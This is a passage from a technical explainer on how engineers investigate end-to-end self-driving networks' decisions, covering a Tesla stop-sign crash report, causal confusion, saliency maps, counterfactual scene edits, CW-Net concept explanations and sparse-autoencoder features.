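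Even less is public about a fatal crash in Buena Vista Township, New Jersey. On the evening of 6 July 2025, a Tesla Model 3 failed to stop at a stop sign and hit a Honda Civic that was turning left. The Civic's driver, 82-year-old Stephen Field, died, and the four people in the Tesla were injured. Local news reports did not mention a driver-assistance system. Electrek's *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* linked the crash to a report Tesla had filed with NHTSA. The place, month and model matched, and the time in Tesla's report was within three minutes of the time police gave.

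In that report, Tesla marked the car's driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged", which is strong evidence that a system was in use shortly before the crash. It does not show that the system was in control at the stop sign, because the federal rule covers any crash in which a system was engaged during the previous 30 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels more than 400 metres in that time.

Tesla withheld its description of the crash, the software version and whether the system was meant to operate on that road, so the public cannot tell whether the car was using FSD or Autopilot, the company's more basic system. Electrek considers FSD more likely because Autopilot does not respond to stop signs, though it acknowledges that drivers sometimes use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for.

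The car may also have been using an optional feature Tesla has offered that makes cars respond to traffic lights and stop signs while using Autosteer, the steering function of Autopilot. According to the release notes quoted in *Autosteer speed restricted after HW3 upgrade*, a thread on a forum for Tesla owners, the feature "may not stop for all traffic controls". What needs explaining depends on which system was in use. If the car was using basic Autopilot without this feature, it had no function for stopping at the sign, and the questions are why the driver relied on it there and why the car allowed this. If it was using FSD, the network may have made a wrong decision.

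The driver may also have overridden the system. After a fatal crash in Katy, Texas, Tesla said that the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator. Electrek suggests that something similar could have happened in Buena Vista, but calls this speculation. The only published speed, Tesla's figure of 4 mph (about 6 km/h) before the crash, doesn't help much. It would fit a car rolling slowly past the sign, but it is hard to reconcile with a fatal impact that set off the airbags. Electrek thinks the figure probably comes from some moment before the collision.

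Tesla says it holds the car's recorder data and the data the car transmitted, which could probably show whether the driver pressed the accelerator and which system was on. Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* reports that Tesla treats the withheld details as confidential business information, as it does in nearly all its reports on customers' cars. Other large manufacturers publish almost all of their crash descriptions, and Electrek reported that Tesla released descriptions of 17 robotaxi crashes in 2026. The New Jersey police were still investigating the Buena Vista crash in September 2026. Electrek has asked them whether they received Tesla's raw data or only the company's interpretation of it.

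## Finding which parts of the scene the decision depended on

An engineer with the complete recording and the original network can rerun a wrong decision, but the rerun does not show which parts of the scene produced it. They may not be the parts a human driver would have used. Imitation learning trains the network to match the driver's actions, so the network can learn to rely on anything in the image that helps predict them.

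### How a network learns the wrong cue

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with two imagined networks that learn from the same drives. One receives a picture of the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes. The other receives the same picture with the dashboard covered.

In the recordings, the light is on whenever the driver brakes, so the first network can match the driver almost perfectly by braking whenever the light is on. This rule fails on the road because the light comes on only when the car brakes, and the network brakes only when the light is on, so it doesn't brake when a pedestrian steps out in front of the car. The second network has less information because it can't see the light, so it has to learn to brake for the pedestrian and drives better as a result.

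A test on new recordings would not reveal the first network's flaw, because the light comes on in those recordings too. De Haan and colleagues produced the same effect in video games by printing the player's previous move on the screen. In Pong, a network trained on these screens predicted the expert's moves better than one trained on ordinary screens, but scored lower when it played.

A record of the car's own recent motion can act like the dashboard light. In *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019) trained networks to imitate the navigation system of the video game Grand Theft Auto V, using 2.5 million frames from the game. Each network received the view ahead and an overhead picture of nearby vehicles and pedestrians. In one version, the overhead picture also showed where the car had just been.

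| Measure (lower is better) | Without motion history | With motion history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on unseen recordings | 0.989 | 0.834 |
| Interventions per 100 metres | 1.30 | 2.94 |
| Collisions per 100 metres | 3.38 | 6.49 |

Giving the network motion history improved its score on recordings but roughly doubled its collisions when it drove. Results varied widely between runs, but the pattern was the same when the team drew the overhead picture with north at the top.

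De Haan and colleagues consider these figures strong evidence of causal confusion. Past positions show what the driver was just doing, and drivers mostly keep doing the same thing, so a network can predict their actions well by repeating recent behavior. Wang and colleagues explain the figures less specifically, saying that the network fitted the expert's recordings too closely. To settle the matter, someone would have to change the history shown to the network while it was driving and check whether its actions changed in response.

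A related fault appears at traffic lights. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, call it the "inertia problem". In recorded driving, a car stopped at a red light is almost always still stopped a moment later, so a network can learn not to accelerate when its speed is low, and may then fail to set off on green. Newer networks still learn such shortcuts. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) calls them an open challenge and notes that a planner can get competitive results using only the car's own motion and its navigation instructions.

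According to Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, Pomerleau's network was steering a Humvee in 1991 when the vehicle approached a bridge and suddenly swerved to one side. Pomerleau grabbed the wheel in time. He later tested the network's responses to many different images in the laboratory and found that it had relied on the wrong cue, the grass at the roadside. The bridge looked different, and the network had no other way to judge the direction of the road.

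Until then, grass had been a reliable cue for steering. Pomerleau (1992) writes in his thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, that the network develops filters for image features that "correlate with the correct steering direction". Correlation was enough for training and for every road with grassy edges, so he could not have predicted the problem at the bridge from the network's earlier driving.

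### What a saliency map marks

A saliency map is a picture marking the parts of an image that most influenced a network's output. Nvidia's team made such maps for PilotNet, the company's lane-keeping network. PilotNet has five layers that produce feature maps, grids that record where in the image certain patterns occur. Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network … Steers a Car*, combine them in four steps:

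1. Average all the feature maps in each layer, which leaves one grid per layer.
2. Enlarge the top layer's grid to the size of the grid below it.
3. Multiply the two grids, position by position.
4. Enlarge the result, multiply it by the next grid down, and continue until it is the size of the camera image. Then rescale the values to between 0 and 1.

Multiplying the layers' values keeps a place bright only if it is active in every layer. With three layers instead of five and invented values, a lane line at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would end up at about 0.50, and a shadow at 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 would end up at about 0.02. In *VisualBackProp*, Bojarski, Choromanska and colleagues (2018) base this method on the intuition that deeper layers contain less irrelevant information. The lower layers supply the fine detail that the deeper ones lack.

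The maps highlighted lane lines and the bases of other cars, but not a line that was part of a pedestrian crossing. On a road without markings they highlighted parked cars, and in another picture the grass at the road's edge. Bojarski and colleagues count highlighting the grass as a success, since human drivers also use it to see where the road ends. But grass also misled Pomerleau's network. The map can show that the grass activates the network, but not what the car will do where the grass stops.

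The team then checked whether the highlighted regions affected the steering. In 200 images, they shifted these regions sideways, along with a 30-pixel margin around them, and left the rest of the image in place. The steering changed almost as much as when they shifted the whole image, while shifting only the background had a much smaller effect. This is good evidence that the highlighted regions together guided the steering. However, the test did not separate the effect of a lane line from that of a parked car, and it did not cover decisions to stop or go, because PilotNet only kept its lane.

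A highlighted region is not necessarily a cause of the decision. In PilotNet, three more layers turn the feature maps into a steering angle, and the saliency method does not use them. If those layers gave no weight to a strongly active feature, its region would still be bright on the saliency map.

Other methods do take the output into account. Some calculate how much a tiny change to each pixel would alter the output, and others cover parts of the image and measure how much the output changes. Zablocki and colleagues review the problems with these methods. Some mainly trace the edges in the image, even when the network is untrained and its weights are random. Different methods can also produce different maps for the same decision, and it is not obvious which is right. People who choose the map that looks most sensible may end up with an explanation that is plausible but not faithful to how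 the network made the decision.

Even an accurate map would show only where in the scene the network found the information it used. If the map highlighted the traffic light, it would not show whether the network had identified the light as green, or had identified it as red and set off anyway.

Many newer networks have attention weights, which set how much information from each part of the input goes into each step of the calculation. Developers often display these weights as an explanation. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (Lusvarghi and Gozalvez, 2026) compared them with the effect of removing each object from more than 80,000 simulated scenes. The planner it tested receives a list of objects instead of camera images, so objects are easy to remove. An object counted as relevant if removing it changed the planned speed by more than 2 metres per second or the path by more than 1.5 metres on average.

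At the most sensitive setting, attention highlighted the relevant object near intersections about 85% of the time when there was only one, but fewer than half of the relevant objects when there were two. At the most selective setting, only about half of the objects it highlighted at intersections were relevant.

In one scene, the attention weights highlighted the car directly ahead, which was leaving the intersection and hardly affected the plan, but not a vehicle crossing the planner's path. An investigator who relied on those weights would have attributed the plan to the wrong car. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest that training may be responsible, because the planner learned from an expert program that sets its speed mainly according to the vehicle ahead.

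### Changing the scene and running it again

Removing an object and rerunning the network is a counterfactual test, which changes one thing in a scene to check whether the decision changes. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) used such tests on the same planner. The planner correctly steered around roadworks in its lane. When the team moved the roadworks to the opposite lane, the planner still swerved as if they were in its own. When they removed the traffic cones but left the warning sign, it did not react to the obstacle. The planner had learned a fixed response to cones, which its successful drives had not revealed.

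Camera images are harder to edit than object lists. An engineer can cover an object with a grey patch, or erase it and have a program fill in the background. Image generators can also change the appearance of one region, such as a traffic light, while preserving the layout of the scene. According to Zablocki and colleagues, an edit that explains a decision must change the decision, alter as little as possible and produce a scene that could plausibly occur.

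The last requirement matters because a network's response to unfamiliar images can be erratic. If an engineer covers a traffic light with a grey rectangle and the car brakes, it may be reacting to the rectangle, which appears in no ordinary recording. In extreme cases, a change too small for people to notice can reverse a network's output. An edit can also look perfect and still produce an impossible scene. If an engineer changes a light from green to red, the pedestrians will still be waiting and the cars will still be driving through.

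One safeguard is to make a comparable edit to a part of the scene that should not matter. *SPHINX* (2026) reports that, in a test on 13 frames, covering the regions marked as important changed a network's steering, while covering random regions of the same size hardly did. The size of the patch therefore does not explain the difference, but its position might, since a patch in the middle of the road may be more disruptive than one in the sky.

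In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested six publicly released driving policies with more controls. They erased a pedestrian from real camera frames and filled the gap with generated background. A separate detection program found the pedestrian in every original frame but in only 8.5% of the edited ones. Pasting similar patches onto empty road showed that the editing itself accounted for at most 5–17% of the effect.

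The team then looked at the 787 cases across the six policies in which the plan made without the pedestrian came within a metre of where the pedestrian would be. The pedestrian's presence both moved the plan by at least half a metre and added at least half a metre of clearance in only 15 of these cases (1.9%). Darkening the whole picture to resemble night moved every policy's plan more than erasing the pedestrian did. Three policies planned to drive faster in the darkened scenes, one by 37%.

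One policy, DiffusionDrive, mostly kept clear of pedestrians because it planned to travel only half as far as the human driver had. It would usually have stopped short on an empty road as well, so an observer could wrongly think it had yielded to the pedestrian.

These results do not measure how often real collisions would happen, because Yang and colleagues compared single plans covering 2.5 seconds and did not let the cars drive on and plan again. In all but 53 of the 787 cases, they also replaced the recorded speed, often zero, with 4 or 8 metres per second, which may have created unfamiliar combinations of speed and image. But the avoidance rate was just as low in the 53 cases that kept the recorded speed, with only one avoidance. The comparison with darkness is weaker evidence, because the darkened frames were not real night pictures and the policies may have been responding to how strange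 they looked.

### Testing the rival causes of the red-light error

In the invented red-light case, the network may have missed the red light, taken the left-turn lane's green arrow for its own signal, or followed the pickup ahead. An engineer can work out beforehand what each cause predicts:

| Edit to the recording | Missed the red light | Took the arrow for its own signal | Followed the pickup |
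|---|---|---|---|
| Mask the red light | Sets off, costs unchanged | Sets off, costs nearly unchanged | Sets off, at a lower cost |
| Keep the turn signal red | Sets off | Waits | Sets off |
| Remove the pickup from every frame | Plans to set off from the start | Sets off when the arrow changes | Waits |

Masking the red light is the least informative edit, because the car set off with the light in view and removing a reason to wait will not stop it. Only the costs the network assigns to candidate trajectories could show whether the light had any effect. If the network detected the red light but followed the pickup anyway, the light should have raised the cost of setting off, and masking it should lower that cost. The difference may be small, and the patch itself could also affect the costs.

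Keeping the turn signal red tests the second cause directly, and removing the pickup distinguishes all three causes. Holding the pickup in place would not, because the car would wait behind it in every case.

The turn signal is also easy to edit realistically. The car was standing still, so the engineer can copy the red signal from an earlier frame into the same position in the later ones. Removing the pickup is harder, because the engineer has to erase it and its shadow from every frame and camera view that the network uses. The camera also recorded the road behind the pickup only after it had left, and by then the other traffic had moved on.

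### When no single cause explains the decision

The table assumes that only one cause was at work, but the arrow and the pickup may both have contributed. Suppose the network gives waiting a cost of 1.4 and starts with a high cost for setting off on red. A green arrow nearby and a departing vehicle ahead each reduce that cost. These are the (invented) results for two possible networks:

| What the scene contains | Network that needs both cues | Network that needs either cue |
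|---|---|---|
| Green arrow and departing pickup | 0.6, sets off | 0.6, sets off |
| Green arrow only | 1.5, waits | 1.3, sets off |
| Departing pickup only | 1.5, waits | 1.3, sets off |
| Neither | 2.4, waits | 2.0, waits |

In the network that needs both cues, removing either one keeps the car at the stop line. An engineer who edits only the arrow will report that the car responded to the wrong signal, while a colleague who edits only the pickup will report that it followed the vehicle ahead. Each has found a cue that the car needed in order to go, but neither cue was enough by itself.

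The network that needs only one cue is easier to misjudge. The car waits only when both the arrow and the pickup are removed, so an engineer who removes them one at a time sees no change and may conclude that both were irrelevant.

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez removed objects from the scene one at a time. This works when two slow vehicles block both lanes, since removing either one frees a lane. It can fail when two pedestrians cross side by side. If one is removed, the car still has to stop for the other, so neither would count as relevant. Testing combinations solves this problem, but their number grows quickly. Ten possible factors, each present or absent, give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 scenes, and many of these would look nothing like ordinary traffic.

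Zablocki and colleagues note that different counterfactual explanations can account for the same decision equally well and even contradict each other, so an engineer should report which edits and combinations they tried, not just the first one that changed the decision. Editing the image also cannot show whether the network processed the arrow and the pickup separately or through a single internal feature that links a lead car to traffic lights.

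### Training a network to use localised features

Developers can also try to make a network easier to read from the start. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, did this with TCP, a network that drives in the CARLA simulator using one front camera. They added a term to its training objective that encourages sparse, localised features, so that each feature map responds to a small part of the image and different maps respond to different parts:

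L = −Σᵢⱼ max(sᵢⱼ¹, sᵢⱼ², …, sᵢⱼⁿ)

Here sᵢⱼˡ is the share of map l's activity at position (i, j), scaled down if the map is weak overall, and n is the number of maps. Suppose there are two equally strong maps and two positions. If both maps have 90% of their activity at the first position, the larger of the two maps' values is 0.9 at the first position and 0.1 at the second, which add up to 1.0. If one map has 90% of its activity at the first position and the other has 90% at the second, the larger value is 0.9 at both positions, which adds up to 1.8. Training minimises L, the negative of this sum, so it favours maps that concentrate on different positions.

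On a set of test routes, the modified network's average driving score rose from 53.1 to 61.9 out of 100, and the share of each route it completed rose from 88% to 98%. Red-light violations fell from 0.04 to 0.01 per kilometre, but stop-sign violations rose from 0.09 to 0.14. On CARLA's public leaderboard, the network came fourth of 31 entries with a score of 70.7, compared with 58.6 for the team's own reproduction of TCP. Red-light violations there fell from 0.09 to 0.05 per kilometre, and stop-sign violations stayed at 0.17.

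Mirzaie and Rosenhahn also compared saliency maps from the two networks with the positions of pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and traffic lights. In one simulated town, the share of these objects' area that the maps covered rose from 9% to 30%, with similar gains in three others. With both networks, though, only about 2% of the highlighted area in the first town fell on these objects. The new maps therefore probably covered more of the objects by highlighting a larger area, and were not clearly better at singling them out.

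The paper calls the link between interpretability and fewer infractions a correlation, but it also says the network detects objects better because it is more interpretable. The comparison supports only the narrower claim that adding the new term to the training improved driving in simulation. The term may have done this by making the network use more varied information, and the changed maps may be a by-product.

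Infractions can also change for reasons unrelated to what a network detects, as Mirzaie and Rosenhahn argue about the stop signs. The simulator counts a stop if the car slows to 2 metres per second within a marked area. The original TCP met this condition more often because it drove more slowly and hesitantly, not because it recognised the signs better. The drop in other infractions could also have unrelated causes. To find out whether the network now stops at red lights because of the regions its maps highlight, the team would have to alter those regions and see whether it still stops.

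## Reading the network's internal concepts

To find out how a network represents things like the green arrow and the departing pickup, engineers have to examine the numbers it calculates between the camera images and the trajectory. Two methods published in 2026 translate these numbers into concepts, which are patterns people can name, such as "approaching a stopped vehicle".

### Why one unit rarely stands for one thing

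The simplest approach is to collect the images that activate a single unit most strongly and name the unit after what they share. Pomerleau could do something like this with the tiny ALVINN network, but in a larger network the images for one unit often have nothing in common. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) gives the usual explanation: networks often learn more features than they have units. Each feature is then a pattern across several units, which it shares with other features.

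Suppose a layer has only two units but has to record three things (the numbers are invented). A cyclist on the right sets the units to (1, 0), a lorry ahead sets them to (0, 1), and roadworks set them to (0.7, 0.7). Later layers can distinguish the three by combining both units. An engineer who watches only the first unit will see it respond to both cyclists and roadworks, and will find no sensible name for it. The network can also confuse a cyclist and a lorry with roadworks, because the two produce the same pattern when each registers at 0.7. This causes few errors if they rarely appear together at that strength.

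An engineer who wants to name the network's internal concepts therefore has to work with combinations of units. One way is to choose the concepts beforehand and rebuild the end of the network so that it computes every decision from them. Another is to search for combinations the network already uses and name them afterwards.

### A planner that scores trajectories by named concepts

The Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) uses concepts chosen beforehand. Researchers at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional published it in *Nature* in September 2026. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, a 2024 preprint by Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, described an earlier version.

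The planner inside CW-Net is not an end-to-end policy in the full sense. It receives no camera images, only a processed scene in which a perception module has already identified the road users. The scene also includes the map and the route. From this point on, the planner is a neural network that works in four steps:

1. Encode the scene as a list of numbers.
2. Generate a set of candidate trajectories.
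3. Combine each trajectory with the encoded scene into a new list of numbers, zᵢ.
4. Turn each zᵢ into a reward, which is higher the more the trajectory resembles human driving.

The car follows the trajectory with the highest reward. Kenny and colleagues trained this planner on 80 hours of expert driving.

CW-Net changes only the last step. It replaces the layer that calculates the reward with a concept classifier, C, and a new scoring layer, R′:

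r′ᵢ = R′(C(zᵢ))

The classifier assigns each concept, such as "close to cyclist", a probability for a given trajectory. The new scoring layer calculates the reward r′ᵢ from the classifier's output alone. During training, the developers leave the earlier layers unchanged. They train the classifier on scenes labelled by type, and the scoring layer to choose the same trajectories as the original planner. The labelled dataset contains 130 million examples, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. In the preprint's simulations, adding CW-Net changed every measure of driving performance by less than 1%.

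No information can bypass the classifier, so two trajectories with identical concept values must receive the same reward. Kenny and colleagues therefore call the explanations causally faithful, whereas saliency maps come with no comparable guarantee.

### Three stops on a test track

The team installed CW-Net in a Motional car and tested it on closed ground, with a display that showed the safety driver the concept values as percentages. At one spot, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the reason. But the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before the car stopped, although there was no vehicle ahead. When the team removed the cone, the car stopped in the same place again, with almost the same changes in speed and in the concept's value.

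This rules out the cone as the cause. The evidence for the phantom vehicle is less direct: the timing of the peak, and the fact that the planner can only use concepts. A stronger test would have held that concept's value at zero to see whether the car drove on.

CW-Net also does not explain why the phantom vehicle appeared. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that it can link a stop to the kind of training scene the current scene resembles, but cannot explain the resemblance. Something about the location must have raised the value, perhaps a detail of the map or an object at the roadside. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Momchil Tomov (2026), a Motional researcher who helped develop the method, writes that the explanation helped the team resolve the fault, but does not describe the repair.

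In another test, the car repeatedly stopped just before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver blamed the zone, but the display showed a high value for "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car away from parked vehicles, the value fell and the car set off.

The evidence is weaker here than in the cone test. Moving the car changes its position relative to everything around it, not only the zone. The planner had also performed slightly worse in simulation when starting from a standstill, which could have contributed. The team ran this test with a variant of CW-Net in which the concepts run alongside the original scoring and do not determine it, so a high concept value could accompany the stop without causing it.

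In the most worrying test, the car stopped for a cyclist every time, but the value for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed this and began switching on self-driving at lower speeds. Kenny and colleagues later found that the perception module had detected the cyclist but the planner had no input for cyclists. The planner had chosen trajectories that would have hit the cyclist, and separate backup rules had stopped the car.

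The planner would have scored perfectly on a count of successful stops. The low reading alone did not prove that the planner was at fault, because the classifier could have missed a cyclist whom the planner had taken into account. Engineers could settle the question because the car was modular up to the planner. They could find the cyclist in the perception module's output and then check what the planner received. In a policy that works directly from camera images, a low reading would leave open whether the network had missed the cyclist or had recorded the cyclist in a form that the classifier had not learned to recognise.

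### Whether the explanations help people

The track tests depended on the safety driver's judgement, so the team also ran online studies. In the preprint, 120 participants followed re-creations of the three incidents. One group saw CW-Net's explanation and the other saw a generic one, and everyone rated how much they agreed with the driver's mistaken first theory. The average rating was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanation and 5.46 with the generic one. The difference is large, but the task was easy because participants only had to doubt a theory after seeing an explanation that contradicted it.

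Participants had to do more in the *Nature* version's studies. *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, from The Rundown, describes one study with nine Motional experts and 30 nonexperts, and another that analysed the answers of 99 people. In the larger study, participants who saw concept explanations predicted what the car would do better than those who saw information about its speed and steering, even during surprising events.

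Some of the material came from public roads in Las Vegas, where a person drove the car manually, so it does not include situations that the planner's own choices would have created. The participants also watched from a safe place. According to The Rundown, the project's website says that drivers needed time to interpret the percentages and that a display in a production car must not distract them. The studies do not establish that the explanations reduce crashes.

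### When the display names the wrong concept

In the CW-Net preprint, the classifier found an average of 77% of the cases in which a concept applied, but only 23% of the cases it flagged were correct, averaged over the concepts. Its mean accuracy was 54%. MIT News gives a much more favorable account, writing that the large dataset allows CW-Net to identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings. According to The Rundown, the *Nature* version's supplementary results also include classification errors.

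If a concept applies to 50 out of 1,000 scenes, a classifier with the preprint's average figures would find about 38 of them and wrongly flag about 130 others. A driver who saw "close to cyclist" light up that often with no cyclist around would probably stop looking at the display.

A concept can be wrong about the road and still faithfully explain the car's behavior. If the planner brakes because the classifier has given "approaching stopped vehicle" a high value on an empty road, the display shows the real cause of the braking. That is useful to an engineer, but a passenger may look for a vehicle that is not there.

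It is a more serious problem if the highest value on the display did not determine the choice. The display shows the concept values for the chosen trajectory, but the planner's choice depends on how the candidates differ. Suppose the scoring layer simply adds the first two values in this table to four times the third (all numbers are invented):

| Concept | Brake | Drive on |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching stopped vehicle | 0.72 | 0.72 |
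| Close to another vehicle | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Close to cyclist | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Reward | 1.31 | 1.11 |

The car brakes, and the display shows 72% for a stopped vehicle and 6% for a cyclist. The stopped-vehicle value is the same for both trajectories, so it cannot have affected the choice. The entire difference in reward comes from the cyclist, whom the display seems to rule out, so most people would wrongly conclude that the car is braking for a stopped vehicle. Tomov writes that if the car brakes, a given concept triggered the braking and the car can identify that concept. But CW-Net's design guarantees only that the concept values together determined the choice.

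In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) measured how large this gap can be. Their coauthor Julie Shah also helped lead the work on CW-Net. They applied CW-Net to two simpler tasks, keeping a simulated aircraft in formation behind another and driving a car around a video game track. They took pairs of situations whose labels differed in one concept, such as climbing and diving, swapped concept values between them and measured how much each swap changed the output. Swapping the values of a concept absent from both situations should have had no effect.

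In the aircraft task, two of the four concepts applied at any time, and they accounted for 50.0% of the total effect. In the driving game, one of three applied and accounted for 33.1%. Spreading the effect evenly over all the concepts, whether or not they applied, would give about the same shares. The classifier recognised the concepts correctly in 90% to 98% of cases, but in these two tasks its accurate labels gave almost no information about which concepts the output depended on.

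Rountree and colleagues propose a different design, which represents each concept as a list of numbers that shrink towards zero when the concept is absent. An absent concept then adds almost nothing to the output, and extra training terms penalize any remaining influence. Together, these changes raised the share to 94.5% in the aircraft task and 89.8% in the driving game, with most of the gain coming from the design.

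In the driving game, the new design reproduced the original actions less precisely than CW-Net, with a mean squared error of 0.042 compared with 0.0015, although both could complete the track. It was also sensitive to bad labels. When the team made 10% of the labels wrong, the share in the aircraft task fell from 97.3% to 71.6%, but the accuracy of the concepts hardly changed, so an ordinary accuracy check would not have revealed the problem.

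Neither task involved Motional's planner, which uses different concepts and was trained on far more data. Its concepts may account for more of the effect when they apply. But the results from the simpler tasks show that developers cannot infer this from the architecture and have to measure it.

### Searching for the features a network already uses

Motzkus and Bernhard worked with networks that do receive camera images. Their main example is GTRS, which also receives the car's speed, its acceleration and a route command. It scores candidate trajectories and has a separate output, or "head", for each of several criteria, including progress, collisions, staying on the road and obeying traffic lights.

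Just before these heads, they inserted a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites the activity of a layer as a limited number of active features and then tries to reconstruct the original activity from them. Training minimises the average error of the reconstruction:

minimise over E and D: (1/N) Σₚ ‖xₚ − D·E(xₚ)‖²

Here xₚ is the layer's activity for trajectory p, and N is the number of trajectories in the training data. The encoder E turns this activity into a list of feature values and sets all but the k largest to zero. The matrix D holds one pattern of unit activity for each feature, and the reconstruction is the sum of the active features' patterns. A further training term reactivates features that have stayed inactive for a long time.

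In the two-unit example, the activity (0.7, 0.7) could mean roadworks, or a cyclist and a lorry at 0.7 each. If k is 1, the encoder can use only one feature, so it has to use the one for roadworks. That is usually right, because a cyclist and a lorry rarely appear together, but it is wrong when they do.

Motzkus and Bernhard chose an autoencoder with 256 features, of which at most 64 can be active at once. They recommend using the method on a layer with about 256 units. The autoencoder would then have no more features than the layer has units, although the usual argument for sparse autoencoders depends on having more. They kept it small because, in larger versions, simple quantities such as the car's speed tended to spread over several features, and the features were more at risk of merely memorising recorded scenes.

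The chosen version preserved 99.5% of the variation in the layer's activity, but inserting it lowered the network's overall score on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives, from 0.524 to about 0.496. A version with 1,024 features preserved slightly less of the variation but scored 0.552, higher than the original network. Small reconstruction errors can evidently improve or worsen the driving.

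The autoencoder does not name its features, so Motzkus and Bernhard looked at the scenes that activated each feature most strongly and grouped features that tended to be active together. Some groups corresponded to intersections and lane markings, to following other road users, or to driving on straight roads. They also traced each feature's influence back to the camera images and removed whole inputs to see which features changed. In the second network they studied, iPAD, removing the rear camera changed nothing, so iPAD may not have used that camera.

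Many features still have no clear name, and Motzkus and Bernhard consider a complete dictionary generally infeasible. Even a well-named feature can be active without supporting the decision. In one scene where the car went straight, a feature for yellow markings at left turns was highly active but counted against the chosen trajectory. From a list of active features, an engineer would have learned that a left turn was possible there, but not why the car went straight.

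### The feature for a car ahead

To find out whether a feature affects a score, Motzkus and Bernhard use patching. They replace the feature's value with its average over the dataset, leave all the other features alone and recalculate the score. The effect of feature i on head h is

Iₕᵢ = average of |fₕ(z) − fₕ(z with zᵢ set to its average)|

where z is the list of feature values and fₕ is the score from head h. If a feature's value is 3.0 in some scene and its average is 0.4, for example, the test sets it to 0.4. If the traffic-light score then falls from 0.96 to 0.91, the effect in that scene is 0.05 (again with invented numbers).

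Testing every feature this way would take too long, so they first estimate the effects from the gradient, which measures how the score responds to a tiny change in each feature. They then patch only the features with the largest estimated effects. Finally, they discard any link that is weak compared with the strongest link to the same head.

Several features responded to a vehicle ahead but differed in sensitivity to its distance, type and colour. As expected, these features influenced the scores for collisions and progress. One of them, feature 58, also influenced the traffic-light score, which Motzkus and Bernhard attribute to a correlation in the training data, where a vehicle close ahead often means the car is approaching an intersection or traffic light.

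This kind of link could have caused the error in the invented case, where the car followed a pickup through a red light. If the network treats a stopped vehicle as a sign that it must stop for the light, it might treat a departing vehicle as a sign that it may go. The patching result supports only the first half of this explanation, because it shows that changing the value of feature 58 changed the traffic-light score. It doesn't show that the network would run a red light when the vehicle ahead left.

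Part of the influence may be reasonable, because a trajectory that stays behind a vehicle waiting at the stop line cannot cross the line on red. The strength of the link is also uncertain. The method compares each link with the strongest one to the same head, so it can keep a link even when all the effects on that head are small. A better test would use scenes with a red light and a departing vehicle, and check whether patching feature 58 changes the chosen trajectory from going to waiting.

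The traffic-light head is also hard to study because it gives its highest score to scenes with no violation, including every scene without a traffic light. The highest-scoring scenes are therefore of little use for finding out how the network recognises a red light. Motzkus and Bernhard recommend looking at the lowest scores instead, and suggest that future networks score violations directly.

### Repair by switching off features

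An autoencoder also lets engineers change the network without retraining it. Motzkus and Bernhard set three features to zero in every scene. They chose feature 177 because it had a negative influence on several heads, and features 59 and 71 because they were closely correlated with 177 and also had a strong influence. They do not say what any of the three represents, so the choice was based on the features' effects rather than an understanding of them.

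| Measure (higher is better) | All features on | Three features off |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving in the right direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Avoiding collisions the car would cause | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Keeping enough time before a possible collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.9987 | 0.9989 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

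The overall score rose well above the 0.524 of the original network without an autoencoder, but the gain over the 0.552 with an untouched 1,024-feature autoencoder was smaller. Inserting an autoencoder can by itself change the score by several hundredths, so some of the gain over the original network may have little to do with what the three features mean.

Progress fell by about 16%, which may explain part of the improvement. As with DiffusionDrive in the pedestrian tests, a car that plans a shorter path has fewer chances to leave the road or hit anything. Motzkus and Bernhard also describe the new behaviour as more conservative. In their examples, though, the altered network tends to stay in its lane, which a shorter path alone would not explain. Comparing the altered network with the original driving at reduced speed would separate the two effects.

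The experiment provides almost no evidence about red lights because the network already scored 0.9987 for obeying them, which left hardly anything to repair. To fix a fault like the one in the invented case, a developer would need scenes in which the network runs red lights.

NAVSIM also limits the conclusions because it scores planned trajectories against recorded scenes, in which other road users do not react to the car. The extended score used here also includes generated next steps of a scene, which brings it closer to real driving. Motzkus and Bernhard describe the result as improved closed-loop behaviour, but they call NAVSIM an open-loop benchmark in their introduction.

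Such a test can show that the altered network plans fewer trajectories that leave the road in situations like the recorded ones, but not how small errors accumulate over a whole drive. It also cannot show what happens when a more cautious car waits to turn left across a steady stream of traffic. The lower progress score could mean either that the car waits for a safer gap or that it never turns.

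### Using both methods on the red-light error

An engineer using CW-Net to examine the invented red-light case would need concepts such as "red light for this lane", "green arrow for another lane" and "vehicle ahead moving off", and many labelled examples of each. If nobody had thought to include the arrow, it could influence the decision only through the values of other concepts. The display might then show "vehicle ahead moving off" when the arrow was partly responsible. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels and could reveal an unexpected feature for the arrow. But the engineer would have to recognise that feature among hundreds of others, and it might also respond to something else.

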